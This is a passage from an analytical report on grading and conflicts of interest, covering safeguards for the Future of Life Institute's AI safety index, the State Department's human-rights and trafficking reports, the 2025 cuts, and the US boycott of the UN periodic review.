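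Disclosing interests takes little effort, and the Future of Life Institute already has suitable questions. In its survey, it asks companies whether their outside testers have financial ties to the company, have a role in its governance, or depend on it commercially. The institute could put the same questions to its own reviewers and major donors and publish the answers. But readers still wouldn't know how far to adjust a grade. They could learn that Revanur runs a campaign group, for example, without knowing whether she marked OpenAI too harshly.

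Recusal, in which a reviewer steps aside from a case, works well for narrow conflicts. SaferAI could have asked an outsider to score G42, and a reviewer who advises a company could leave its grades to the rest of the panel. But a reviewer who campaigns for regulation of the whole industry would have to step aside from grading every company. The institute could instead calculate the results with and without the reviewers who lead campaign groups and publish both. If the grades barely changed, the objection to those reviewers would be much weaker.

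The grader could also separate grading from campaigning. Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank keep the rankings inside the *Doing Business* team until they were final and protect the team from senior managers. A campaigning organisation could give its grading staff a fixed budget for several years and let them choose the indicators and publish the results without approval from its policy team. The Future of Life Institute leaves the grading to its panel, but its account of the method doesn't describe any such barrier among its own staff, and the institute directs corrections to its policy mailbox. Under full separation, its campaigners would have to accept indicators they didn't choose and results they didn't like.

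The Gujarat experiment suggests two further safeguards. The institute could draw its reviewers by lot from a long list of qualified people, including some nominated by the companies, so that nobody could accuse it of picking a friendly panel. It could also pay a second panel to re-grade a random fifth of the results without seeing the original grades. The index has 54 domain grades (nine companies times six domains), so the second panel would re-grade about eleven. This panel could offer only another opinion, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the pollution. Still, if people with no ties to campaign groups gave similar grades, companies would find it much harder to blame a bad grade on the institute's politics.

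## How governments write human-rights country reports

A government can pay for grading without charging those it grades, so its officials don't have to please clients. But they answer to political leaders, who may want to flatter an ally or embarrass a rival. The US State Department has faced this pressure for almost fifty years in writing its annual *Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, which describe how nearly 200 countries and territories treat the people who live there. The reports contain no grades, but scholars convert them into numerical scores, and officials and judges use them in decisions about weapons, aid and asylum.

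### What Congress asked for

In the 1970s Congress amended the Foreign Assistance Act, the main law on American foreign aid, to restrict aid to any government engaged in "a consistent pattern of gross violations of internationally recognized human rights". Section 502B, added in 1974 and strengthened in 1976, covers security aid, and Section 116, added in 1975, covers development aid. Both sections require the secretary of state to report to Congress every year on human-rights conditions in the countries that receive aid, according to *Global Human Rights* (2025), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

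The Department published its first reports in 1977. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, they covered only countries that received American aid. In 1979 Congress extended them to all other members of the United Nations. Congress also kept adding subjects, such as press freedom, antisemitism and, in 2023, transnational repression, in which a government threatens or attacks its critics abroad. The Department added others on its own. By law the reports are due on 25 February, less than two months after the end of the year they cover, but the Department has often published them in March or April.

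The Department doesn't report on the United States, and the law doesn't require it to. This weakens its standing with the governments it criticises, which often reply by pointing to American abuses. Those replies have some basis. *U.S. standing on human rights is falling fast* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article by a co-founder of the Human Rights Measurement Initiative, cites a dataset that scores more than 190 countries on torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. The United States never ranked higher than 81st in it between 2001 and 2021. This record makes the Department's account of another country's prisons easier to dismiss, even when the account is accurate.

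The Department describes abuses country by country, but it has not stated which governments show "a consistent pattern of gross violations", the standard on which the aid restrictions depend. The law doesn't require a public list. The Congressional Research Service finds that the executive branch has seldom used the reports to restrict aid under the two sections. Some human-rights advocates see this as a failure to obey the law, but it may also help the people who write the reports. An official can write that a country's police torture prisoners without forcing the president to cut off its aid, so her colleagues have less reason to object to the sentence.

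### From the embassy to Washington

The Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, a part of the State Department, has traditionally run the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2024) describes how it worked before the changes of 2025:

1. By July, the bureau sends every embassy instructions on what to cover.
2. Embassy officers write a first draft and submit it in September or October. They use their own contacts, foreign officials, campaign groups, international organisations and human-rights defenders.
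3. The bureau's staff edit the draft.
4. Other State Department offices and the embassy comment on the edited text, and the Labor Department may contribute to the parts on workers' rights.
5. The bureau updates the text by the end of the year and prepares it for publication.

An embassy has access that no private grader of AI developers can match. Its officers live in the country and can meet victims and raise allegations with the government in person. But they also have to work with that government, so they have a reason to write a mild first draft. In the fourth step, other offices can object. An official responsible for trade talks or military cooperation with the country may want a sentence softened, and the bureau has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to keep the original wording.

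This process can work reasonably well. The Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the bureau had "established generally effective processes" for producing the reports. But the process depends on people in Washington who know each country and whose job is to defend the findings. In 2025 the Trump administration closed most of the bureau's offices, including most of those with specialists on human rights in particular countries. Officials who want to protect a relationship with a foreign government now probably face less resistance.

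### Turning prose into a number

Because the Department neither grades nor ranks countries, a reader can't easily compare two of them or see whether one has improved. Political scientists therefore read the reports and assign scores themselves. One of the most widely used systems is the Political Terror Scale, which measures violence and imprisonment by the state. It has five levels, and a higher score is worse:

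| Level | What the coder should find in the report |
|---|---|
| 1 | A secure rule of law; no imprisonment for political views; torture is rare |
| 2 | Some imprisonment for non-violent political activity, but of few people; torture and beatings are exceptional |
| 3 | Extensive political imprisonment; political murders and brutality may be common |
| 4 | Abuses reach large numbers of people; murder, disappearance and torture are common, mainly among those active in politics |
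| 5 | Terror reaches the whole population, and the leaders set no limits on it |

Coders score the State Department's report separately from the one by Amnesty International, a campaign group that also reports on most countries each year. They must ignore anything they know about the country from outside the text they are scoring.

The US State Department's *Uzbekistan 2024 Human Rights Report* shows how much a coder depends on detail. The summary cites credible reports of unlawful killings, torture and arbitrary arrest, and finds no significant change during the year. These abuses sound worse than level 1, but the summary doesn't show how common they are. If the rest of the report described a few political prisoners and a few beatings, the coder would choose level 2. Hundreds of political prisoners would suggest level 3, and routine torture and killing of activists would suggest level 4.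 An editor who cut the numbers and examples to save space could therefore change Uzbekistan's score even if the findings stayed the same.

Leaving grades out of a report doesn't stop others from using it to grade its subjects. If the Future of Life Institute published only its evidence on AI developers, somebody else would probably use it to grade the companies, and the institute would have no control over how.

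### Tests for political bias

With scores from two sources, scholars could check whether the Department favoured America's friends. In *How Are These Pictures Different?* (2001), Poe, Carey and Vazquez compared scores based on the Department's reports with scores based on Amnesty's for 1976 to 1995. The scores were mostly similar. Where they differed, the Department had at times been kinder to American friends and trading partners and harsher on left-wing governments, but the gap narrowed over the years. This fits the Congressional Research Service's history of the reports, in which officials in the 1970s worried about publicly criticising allies and critics found the first reports thin and lacking in objectivity, but many observers later considered them more authoritative.

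A difference between the State Department's reports and Amnesty's doesn't prove that the Department is biased, because Amnesty could be too harsh on American allies or the two could have different information. Qian and Yanagizawa (2009) addressed part of this problem in *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting* by looking at the end of the Cold War, when allies against the Soviet Union suddenly became less valuable to Washington. If the Department had been protecting those allies, its reports on them should then have moved toward Amnesty's more than its reports on other countries did.

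Here is how the calculation works, with invented numbers. Each entry is the Department's average score minus Amnesty's, so a negative number means that the Department was kinder:

| Group | During the Cold War | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War allies | -0.5 | -0.1 | +0.4 |
| Other countries | -0.2 | -0.1 | +0.1 |

The Department became tougher on both groups relative to Amnesty, perhaps because its methods improved. But it toughened by 0.3 points more on the allies, and that extra change is the estimate of how much alliance had helped them. With the real data, Qian and Yanagizawa found that being an American ally in the Cold War significantly improved a country's treatment by the Department. The method removes any constant difference between the Department and Amnesty, but the estimate would be biased if Amnesty's treatment of American allies changed at the same time.

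Comparing a country with its own past is also difficult, because embassy officers may learn of a larger share of abuses over time. Suppose a government tortures 100 people in 1980 and 50 in 2010. Officers learn of 20 cases in 1980 and 40 in 2010, because by then there are more campaign groups and victims find it easier to get their stories out. The 2010 report therefore includes twice as many cases as the 1980 report, even though torture has halved.

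Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* that scholars had been misled because monitors had gradually looked harder, found more and counted more acts as abuses. He built a statistical model that combined scores based on annual reports with records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. The model let the standard behind the report-based scores change from year to year. With this adjustment, he found that governments' respect for human rights had improved, whereas the unadjusted scores had shown little progress.

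The correction depends heavily on its assumptions. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) replaced the scores for lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and still got the same improving trend from Fariss's model. The trend therefore seemed to come from the records of mass killings. When they allowed every measure to have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Mass killings can become rarer while torture stays as common, so readers can learn little from either result about a particular kind of abuse.

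This problem applies to any grader that gets better at detecting bad conduct. If the Future of Life Institute finds more incidents at AI developers each year, the developers' grades could fall even if their conduct improves. A grader can check for this by regrading an old case with this year's methods and seeing whether the grade changes.

### The edition of August 2025

The State Department had mostly finished its reports on 2024 by the time President Biden left office, according to CBS News' *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism of El Salvador*. The Trump administration revised them for months and released them on 12 August 2025, more than five months after the deadline. Career officials resisted some of the political appointees' edits, and these disputes delayed the release, according to current and former officials cited in The Wall Street Journal's *State Department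 Issues Human-Rights Report Reflecting Trump Priorities*.

The published reports were about a third as long as the previous year's, by the count in NPR's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*, and those on El Salvador and Moldova were more than 75% shorter. The Department had deleted thousands of violations from the drafts. It no longer separately covered fair trials, privacy, freedom of movement, freedom of assembly or the right to take part in elections. *US* (2025), a statement the campaign group Human Rights Watch issued the same day, also lists women, LGBT people, people with disabilities and government corruption as missing subjects.

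A government can change its reports in two quite different ways. Dropping a subject for every country loses information, but it needn't favour anyone. Softening the text on one country while applying the usual standard to others is bias. Critics accused the administration of both, and some of the best-known examples are easier to explain as across-the-board cuts than others:

| Country | Change in the new edition | Could the dropped subjects explain it? |
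|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | "Credible reports" of abuses gave way to a finding of no credible reports of significant abuses | No, because killings and torture were still covered |
| Israel | Much shorter, with no mention of the humanitarian crisis or death toll in Gaza | Not for the deaths, because the right to life was still covered |
| Hungary | Much lighter criticism | Partly, because critics point to threats to democratic institutions and LGBT people |
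| Brazil | More criticism of court actions that the Department said undermined free speech | No, because dropping subjects can't add criticism |
| South Africa | Conditions had "significantly worsened", partly because of steps towards taking land from Afrikaners | No, for the same reason |

TRT World's *State Department scales back criticism of some Trump allies* describes the changes on El Salvador, Israel, Brazil and South Africa. The Washington Examiner's *State Department releases first human rights report after reshuffling* adds Hungary and Qatar to the countries treated leniently. The Examiner is conservative, so this observation didn't come only from the administration's opponents.

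Cutting the same topic from every country's report can still help some governments more than others. Removing elections greatly helps a government that rigs them but doesn't torture anyone, and does nothing for one that tortures prisoners but holds fair elections. The Department kept freedom of expression in the reports, so it could still criticise Brazil's courts for restricting speech.

### The Department's defence

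The Department said it had "streamlined" the reports to make them more useful, follow the law more closely and match the president's executive orders. Its spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, said the new structure made the reports easier to read and removed "politically biased demands and assertions". Senior officials told The Wall Street Journal that they had still described abuses by the administration's partners, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

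The complaint about length has some merit. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, a former assistant secretary of state for human rights recalls that the annual volume ran to over 1,500 pages in the early 1980s and also became unbalanced. He calls the new edition "a creditable effort", although he thinks the administration's lack of interest in human rights is harming the cause. Some members of Congress also liked the more readable format. The law had never explicitly required many of the subjects that were dropped, and even Human Rights Watch accepts that the edition may meet the statutory minimum. Other members of Congress disagree, because the law requires "a full and complete report" on internationally recognised rights, which arguably include fair trials and free elections.

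The administration also left in findings that were awkward for its own policies. Human Rights Watch points out that the Department described serious abuses in South Sudan, to which the United States had deported people from other countries, and in Rwanda, which had agreed to take 250 deportees. The Department found that conditions in Haiti and Venezuela had significantly worsened, even as the administration was ending temporary protection from deportation for people from both countries. According to Global News, the reports also criticised widespread abuses in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia much as before.

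The report on El Salvador is much harder to defend. The United States was paying El Salvador's government $6 million to hold deported migrants in a high-security prison, so it had a direct interest in calling the country safe. The State Department said it found no credible reports of significant abuses there, yet in the same document it cited reports of extrajudicial killings, disappearances and mistreatment by the police. The Department could have explained why it no longer found such reports credible, but its spokeswoman declined to discuss individual countries.

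Congress could learn much more by obtaining the drafts from 2024 and comparing them with the published reports. Deletions caused by the new structure should appear in the reports on both friends and rivals. If editors removed torture cases from the report on El Salvador but kept similar ones in the report on Iran, a preference for shorter reports wouldn't explain the difference. In October 2025, several members of Congress wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the reports' integrity and asked how the Department had prepared them.

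### The edition on 2025

In November 2025 the Department reportedly told embassies to cover new subjects in the next edition. According to the Congressional Research Service, these included diversity policies, the prevalence of abortion and gender-transition surgery for children. The law doesn't explicitly require any of them. If the Department dropped fair trials partly because Congress hadn't specifically asked for them, the same principle hardly justifies adding diversity policies. The Department seems to have chosen subjects more by the administration's priorities than by the text of the law.

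S. 2611, a Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would require the Department to cover some subjects that the law doesn't yet list. This would stop an administration from dropping those subjects from every country's report, but officials could still treat an ally gently within a required section.

The edition on 2025 was due by 25 February 2026. It is unclear whether the Department has published it.

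### Who relies on the reports

The State Department has described the reports as a resource for Congress, the executive branch and the courts (quoted in The Intercept, 2025). Members of Congress consult them when deciding on foreign aid and weapons sales. Officials use them to apply sanctions and the Leahy Laws, which bar American assistance to foreign security units implicated in gross abuses. The reports have seldom led to formal aid restrictions, so Congress mainly loses a shared set of facts when they omit abuses. A senator who opposes an arms sale could once quote the administration's own account of the buyer's conduct. If that account leaves out the worst episodes, she has to quote a campaign group, which the buyer's supporters can more easily dismiss.

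The reports also affect individual asylum cases. Suppose a woman from El Salvador tells an American immigration judge that the police there tortured her brother and will come for her. She has few documents, so her lawyer tries to show that her story fits what happens in the country. An older State Department report was ideal for this, because the government's lawyer could hardly call his own government's report propaganda. Now he can cite the new edition against her, because it found no credible reports of significant abuses. The judge can still read other sources, but the woman has lost her most persuasive one. Officials in other countries also use the reports to assess asylum claims.

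Researchers can no longer reliably compare the Department's reports across years. A coder who relies only on the text may give El Salvador a better score for 2024 than for 2023, and a scholar may later mistake the change for reform. Fariss's model was built for standards that rise gradually, and it may not adjust well for a sudden fall that affects some countries more than others. Scholars can still use scores based on Amnesty's reports, but they need an independent second source to test those scores for bias, and the Department's reports are now less useful for that purpose.

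The Human Rights Measurement Initiative tries to avoid this dependence on public reports. It surveys human-rights researchers, lawyers and others who follow a country closely about its government's conduct, then uses a statistical model to make the answers comparable between countries. It can also grade the United States, which the State Department won't do. Its co-founder reports in the Los Angeles Times that American performance worsened significantly in 2025 on eight of the nine civil and political rights it measures. An expert survey picks up abuses that no official has published, but many of its respondents work for or with human-rights organisations. A government could object to them much as an AI developer might object to a panel of safety advocates.

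Local activists may lose some protection, because public reporting by the United States has lent credibility to human-rights defenders in closed societies and sometimes made their governments more careful about harming them. Companies also use the reports, and Freedom House's *Assessing the Damage* warns that they will have less information.

The accurate reports also lose some of their value. The new edition may give a Venezuelan lawyer an excellent account of torture, but officials in Caracas can point to the report on El Salvador and say that Washington writes whatever suits it. She would have to show that the report on Venezuela is sound before anyone discussed its contents. Some governments have always dismissed the reports as biased, but neutral readers now have more reason to take that charge seriously.

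### The European Union's report

The European Union publishes an annual report on human rights and democracy, with separate country reports. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, lists editions going back to 2009 on its web page *EU Annual Reports on Human Rights and Democracy*, and posted the edition covering 2025 in August 2026. Unlike the State Department, the EU includes its own territory in the general overview.

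The EU's report is partly a record of its own work. The Brussels Times' *Global democracy faces setbacks as conflicts deepen, EU warns in report* says that the EU's 145 delegations and its member states' embassies kept in regular contact with human-rights defenders, and that an EU-backed programme gave material help to more than 10,000 of them. The EU also criticises the United States for cutting "much of its funding and political support" for human rights and democracy abroad. Such information is useful to readers who want to know how the EU spends its money, but it doesn't help an asylum judge decide whether the police in a particular country torture people.

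The country reports come closer to what the judge needs. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* quotes the latest report on Ethiopia, which covers fighting in the Afar and Amhara regions, restrictions on aid agencies and the continued presence of Eritrean troops. The EU says delays in disarmament and transitional justice (dealing with wartime abuses) have undermined stability, but credits Ethiopia with "significant progress" on its National Dialogue. One would expect this mix of criticism and encouragement from diplomats who have to keep working with the government.

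The EU's reports could replace some of what the State Department has cut, especially on elections and civil society. But EU diplomats also have relationships to protect, so their reports need to be compared with independent sources, as scholars have long done with the American ones.

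## What government grades do to states and to diplomatic relations

Since 2001 the State Department has sorted countries into tiers in its annual *Trafficking in Persons Report*, based on what their governments do about forced labour and sex trafficking. It assigns these grades itself, whereas others turn its human-rights reports into scores. The tiers have legal consequences, and political scientists have studied how governments respond to them.

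### The trafficking tiers

Congress required the report in the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000. The law sets four minimum standards for governments, and the Department decides how far each government meets them. Weber, O'Regan and Rosen (2019), in *The State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report*, explain the categories for Congress. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, give the share of countries in each over roughly the first decade:

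| Category | What the Department has found | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The government fully meets the minimum standards | 18% |
| Tier 2 | It falls short but is making significant efforts | About 50% |
| Tier 2 Watch List (since 2004) | It is in Tier 2 but needs closer scrutiny | 21% |
| Tier 3 | It falls short and is not making significant efforts | 11% |

The tiers measure a government's efforts, not how much trafficking happens in the country. This avoids a problem with the human-rights reports, where a country can look worse because monitors have found more abuses. Ghana moved up to Tier 1 in 2026 after its authorities identified 2,331 victims, compared with 794 a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Ghana becomes Africa's only Tier 1 country in US report* (2026). If the Department had graded countries by known victims, that increase would have counted against Ghana.

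A Tier 3 country can lose some kinds of American aid, along with money from international lenders. The president can waive these penalties and often has. Kelley and Simmons note that the ratings have rarely led to sanctions, partly because of waivers and partly because some of the countries were already under sanctions. The watch list is a warning, and Congress limited how long a country can stay on it, so a government that makes no progress should eventually fall to Tier 3.

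### Whether low grades change laws

Kelley and Simmons tested whether the report led countries to criminalize human trafficking. Fewer than 10% of states had criminalized it when the Department started grading, and about 70% had by the time of the study. Such laws were spreading anyway, partly because of a United Nations treaty adopted in 2000, so the researchers needed to separate the report's influence from that trend.

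The study used data on countries around the world from 2000 to 2011. It estimated how likely each country without a full anti-trafficking law was to pass one in a given year. A law counted as full only if it banned sex and labour trafficking of men, women and children and set minimum sentences of three to five years. The first report rated just 79 countries, which left many unrated ones for comparison.

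Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a law in any given year as countries outside it. The estimates adjust for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, whether the country had ratified the UN treaty, and how many countries in its region already had a law. The results also differed by tier:

| Category | Likelihood relative to an unrated country | With more adjustments, such as for wealth and corruption |
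|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 3.4 times | 2.6 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| Watch list | 4.9 times | 4.6 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 times | 8.2 times |

If an unrated country had a 3% chance of passing a law each year, these ratios would put a Tier 3 country's chance at about 22%. Over five years, the chance would be about 14% for the unrated country and about 70% for the Tier 3 country.

In the first year after a country first fell to the watch list or Tier 3, the increase in its likelihood of passing a law was too small to distinguish from chance. By the third year, the country was about twice as likely to pass one as it would otherwise have been. The delay makes sense, since a government has to draft a bill and get it through parliament.

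The comparison with unrated countries has a weakness. Until 2009 the Department generally included only countries where it had reliable evidence of at least 100 trafficking cases. A government that had started to take trafficking seriously would probably count more cases and so enter the report, and it might also pass a law without American pressure. Kelley and Simmons adjust for missing information, but their measure of it mostly covers subjects other than trafficking.

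Comparing rated countries with each other avoids this problem, but some of those countries had less need of a new law than others. Australia was in Tier 1 for two years before it passed a full law in 2006, so the Department must have thought Australia's existing efforts were good enough. A Tier 3 government typically had more to fix, and a new law was an obvious place to start.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Their main results held when they left out the European Union, whose members had their own duty to pass such laws, and when they left out the report's first four years. They also found no evidence that the United States generally gave low grades to countries that were about to act anyway. They acknowledge that their statistics can't prove that the grades caused the laws. Even so, low grades probably led some countries to pass these laws sooner, though the true effect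 may be smaller than the ratios indicate.

Passing a law is also much easier than enforcing it. The Maldives passed an anti-trafficking law in 2014, but the year to March 2026 was its third in a row with no new prosecutions or convictions, according to Maldives Independent's *No new cases, no victims identified but Maldives escapes human trafficking downgrade* (2026). The newspaper says that whenever the country landed on the watch list, the authorities did "just enough to climb back to Tier 2".

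### Money or reputation

Kelley and Simmons found little sign that governments respond to the tiers because they fear losing aid. Aid by itself had almost no effect on whether a country passed a law, and countries that passed one didn't get more aid afterwards. Being in the report seemed to matter even for countries that received no American aid, although that estimate is imprecise.

In *Scorecard diplomacy*, Kelley later looked for the reasons in what officials said privately. She drew on more than 8,500 American diplomatic cables about trafficking, released through WikiLeaks, and on interviews with 90 people. She found that governments cared a great deal about which countries they were grouped with. One French official asked in disbelief whether France could end up in Tier 2 with Nigeria. Some governments hired public relations firms to improve their image, and many passed laws just before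 the Department's deadline for the next edition.

The cables are strong evidence that foreign officials complained and bargained over their countries' grades. They are weaker evidence that the grades caused reforms, because the American diplomats who wrote the cables had a reason to tell Washington that their work was having an effect.

A grade can also matter more to one official than to the government as a whole. Pakistan's interior ministry issued a press release crediting its minister with getting the country off the watch list. A minister who can claim credit for a better grade has a personal reason to push for the changes that earn it. A grade can also help people outside government press it to improve. After Honduras got a Tier 2 rating in 2004, the newspaper *El Heraldo* told the government to do better because of its "legal and moral obligation", not only because it might lose American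 help.

### When relations change the grade

A country's relations with Washington may also affect its tier. Kelley and Simmons studied the report's first decade and found little evidence that these relations influenced which countries the Department covered. American trade and aid didn't predict how soon a country entered the report, and allies appeared in every tier. Countries that received more aid were slightly more likely to get a low grade, the opposite of what one would expect if the Department were protecting them.

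But the Department may still have adjusted individual grades for tactical reasons. It apparently moved Jordan down to the watch list to speed up a long-stalled trafficking law. This may have helped trafficking victims, but it would mean that the grade was partly a negotiating tool and misled any reader who took it as a plain assessment of Jordan's efforts.

Congress gave officials another reason to care about the grades in 2015, when it barred Tier 3 countries from the trade negotiations it was authorising. The ban was meant to put pressure on foreign governments, but it also put pressure on the Department to move a country up a tier when the United States wanted a trade deal with it, since that is much quicker than waiting for its government to improve. Congress soon amended the law to allow a waiver, which is more honest because the president can go ahead with the talks without anyone having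 to pretend that the country has improved.

By 2019 many members of Congress thought the grading was open to political pressure. Congress passed two laws that reduced the Department's discretion and required it to justify each change of tier. But Weber and colleagues warn that if the rules keep changing and getting more complicated, governments may decide they can't get a better grade and stop trying.

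Bad relations might lower a grade, just as good relations might raise one. In the 2025 edition, the Department put Brazil and South Africa on the watch list while President Trump was in open dispute with both governments and had imposed tariffs on their countries. Lewis and Brunnstrom, in *U.S. puts Brazil, South Africa on human trafficking watch list*, report that the Department credited both with significant efforts but called those efforts insufficient. Its specific reasons were that South Africa had identified fewer victims and started fewer prosecutions, though it had convicted more traffickers, and that Brazil's investigations and prosecutions had both fallen.

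These reasons may be genuine. *Inside the 2025 TIP Report* (2025), by the anti-trafficking campaign group PACT, found that year's rankings broadly in line with earlier ones. Finding out whether politics played a part would require checking whether friendly countries with similar declines kept their rankings. Brazil was still on the watch list in 2026, according to RTP's *Cabo Verde sai da lista de países com tráfico humano* (2026).

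### The 2026 edition

The State Department published its latest Trafficking in Persons Report on 8 October 2026 (*Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report*, 2026), 100 days after the legal deadline of 30 June. The report put 35 governments in Tier 1 and 20 in Tier 3.

The 2025 edition was almost three months late, after the Department cut the staff of its trafficking office by 71%. A deputy secretary defended the cuts to Congress by saying that the people who lost their jobs had mainly been writing reports. This is a weak defence, because Congress requires this report by law.

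The Department moved Hong Kong down to Tier 3 in 2026 but kept the Maldives on the watch list. Both had spent the previous two years on the list. CNA's *Hong Kong rejects US downgrade to lowest tier in human trafficking report* (2026) gives Hong Kong's figures, which look better than those of the Maldives:

| | Hong Kong | Maldives |
|---|---|---|
| New investigations | 11 | None |
| New prosecutions | 1 | None |
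| Convictions | 2 | None |
| Victims identified | 15 | None |
| Result | Moved to Tier 3 | Stayed on the watch list through a waiver |

(Hong Kong's figures are for 2025 and those of the Maldives for the year to March 2026.)

The Department said it gave the Maldives a waiver because the country's government had put enough resources into a written plan that would amount to significant efforts if carried out. Maldives Independent found the grounds for the waiver unclear. The country had already avoided Tier 3 with written plans in 2012, 2013 and 2020. Hong Kong also had an action plan, with a budget of about US$10 million.

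There may be good reasons for the difference. Hong Kong is much larger and richer, so the Department could reasonably expect more from it. Authorities there carried out about 12,100 initial screenings without finding anyone exploited inside the city, which has around 380,000 foreign domestic workers. But a Hong Kong official comparing the two results could fairly suspect that his government's relations with Washington contributed to the difference. The Department could weaken that suspicion by publishing its reasons for each waiver in enough detail for outsiders to compare them.

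### Protest, counter-grading and withheld cooperation

Most governments that dislike a grade complain about it. Hong Kong called its downgrade "entirely unfounded" and accused Washington of double standards. In 2006 Belize's prime minister told Americans to examine "their own decadent societies" before judging his. South Africa called the US State Department's human-rights report on it "inaccurate and deeply flawed", Global News reports, and Britain, France and Germany have rejected American claims that they restrict free speech.

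These protests do the United States little harm, and some contain useful information. Hong Kong argued that more than 50 existing legal provisions protect people just as well as a single trafficking law would. A grader should welcome that argument, because it may show that the standard rewards a particular form of law instead of its results. Kelley thinks low-graded countries often attack the ratings to save face, but sometimes have good cause.

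Some governments respond by grading the government that graded them. China's government, for example, publishes annual reports on human rights in the United States. These reports are meant to make the American judgement look like one side of a quarrel. They don't show that it is wrong, since both governments may be right about each other. They also weaken China's argument that reports on another country's conduct are interference in its internal affairs, because China publishes such reports itself.

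The trafficking report is better protected against this reply than the human-rights reports are because the Department also ranks the United States, but this works only if the Department reports honestly on its own country. ATEST (2025), a coalition of anti-trafficking organisations, complained that the 2025 edition left out large cuts to American anti-trafficking programmes, many of which had begun during the period it covered. ATEST said the circumstances of the release had "tarnished" the report's reputation and credibility.

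A government could also punish the United States by withholding cooperation, but few cases are documented. The closest example is China, which in 2026 failed to provide complete trafficking data for the ninth year in a row, according to ANI's *US State Department report keeps China in Tier 3 over forced labour* (2026). China may be reacting to its Tier 3 grade, or it may simply not want to publish such data.

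There is better evidence that the report has increased the flow of information. Kelley and Simmons note that before the Department began grading, most governments either didn't collect information on trafficking systematically or wouldn't share it. The annual report created a routine in which ministries, prosecutors and border police answer questions from embassies. Even governments with poor grades often take part. Hong Kong rejected its grade but confirmed the Department's screening and victim figures in the same statement. A minister in the Maldives said his government had sent the Department details of long-running cases because it believed they would count in the next review. Cambodia was in Tier 3 in 2025, yet a Cambodian government website hosts the State Department's *2026 Trafficking in Persons Report Assessment Questions*.

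Bad grades may have reduced cooperation even though no cases are documented, because a government that delays a military agreement over a grade probably won't announce the reason. Kelley's cables are the best place to look for such retaliation, and in her summary of them she mentions accusations of arrogance and meddling but no broken-off cooperation. However, the countries most likely to be angry often have little cooperation to withdraw. Besides China, Tier 3 in 2026 included Iran, Russia, North Korea, Cuba and Afghanistan under the Taliban. The United States has rarely given its lowest grade to a close ally, so there is little evidence of how one would respond.

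American power also makes this case unusual. Many governments need trade, visas or military help from the United States, so they keep answering its questions even when they resent the grades. A small nonprofit that grades AI developers has nothing comparable to offer, so the companies may be less willing to keep answering.

### Refusing to be reviewed

The clearest refusal by a state came from the United States. In the UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review, each of the UN's 193 member states reports on its own human-rights record about every four and a half years. Other governments ask questions and make non-binding recommendations, but no state is graded.

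The United States was due for review on 7 November 2025 and didn't attend. The Council rescheduled the review for 10 November 2026, and the United States missed that one too. By consensus, the Council regretted the country's "continued non-cooperation" and set new dates between 18 and 29 January 2027, according to RTTNews' *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026). Israel, the only other country to have missed a review, did so in 2013 but took part less than a year later. No country had missed twice before.

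The United States disputes the reviewers' right to judge it. In 2025 a State Department spokesperson said the country would "not be lectured" by Human Rights Council members such as Venezuela, China or Sudan, according to TRT World's *US becomes second country, after Israel, to boycott mandatory rights review*. In 2026 the Department said that taking part would mean endorsing the Council's work, according to UA.News' *US misses UN human rights review, postponed to January*. Belize's prime minister has made a similar complaint about the State Department, which doesn't consider it a reason to stop grading Belize.

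The objection has some merit, since governments with terrible records do sit on the Council. But it doesn't fully explain the refusal, because the first Trump administration left the Council in 2018 and still took part in the review.

A review can't go ahead without the country concerned, as The Independent's *US skips human rights review by UN body* explains, so any country can block its own review by staying away. Campaign groups had sent in nearly 200 submissions on the United States, so the other governments had plenty to discuss. The Council could change the rule so that a review proceeds on the available evidence if a country misses it twice. The absent government would lose its chance to reply but could no longer prevent the discussion.

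Other governments have reasons not to push for this. In 2025 a Western diplomat told reporters that the American absence was "a blessing in disguise for nervous NATO allies", who no longer had to comment on Trump's record. China and Cuba criticised the United States openly. In 2026 another diplomat said that states were in no rush to confront Washington. When governments review each other, each critic risks harming its own relations with the country it criticises, so a country's rivals may say more than its friends, even though criticism from friends would probably be harder to dismiss.

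Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls for consequences. Without them, other governments may learn that they can skip the review with little penalty. The record so far is somewhat reassuring, since almost every country has attended for nearly twenty years, including many that would have had much to hide.

### Grades that lapse

A grader can also avoid giving offence by failing to renew a grade. Under the International Religious Freedom Act of 1998, the State Department must report to Congress by 1 May each year and identify countries responsible for "particularly severe" violations of religious freedom. These are called "countries of particular concern".

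In March 2026 the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a panel created by Congress, complained that the State Department had repeatedly missed its deadlines and said the latest designations had expired at the end of 2025 because the Department had not made new ones. The Department replied that designations "do not expire", according to JNS's *US religious freedom panel criticizes State Dept, urges action on Syria, Qatar* (2026).

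The dispute leaves it unclear which countries are on the list. A government that was on it can tell its citizens that it no longer is, while the State Department can tell Congress that it still is. By neither deliberately removing a country nor renewing its designation, the Department avoids having to explain a removal or risking the damage a renewal might do to relations, though the delay could also be due to disorganisation or a shortage of staff.

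A law can prevent this by specifying what happens if the grader misses its deadline. Congress could keep every designation in force until the Department publishes a replacement, or end it on a fixed date. Keeping the old grade is usually safer, because otherwise officials could clear a friendly government by doing nothing. But an old grade becomes unfair if the country has improved, so the graded government should be able to demand a new assessment.

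### Whether a legal duty makes a grade less offensive

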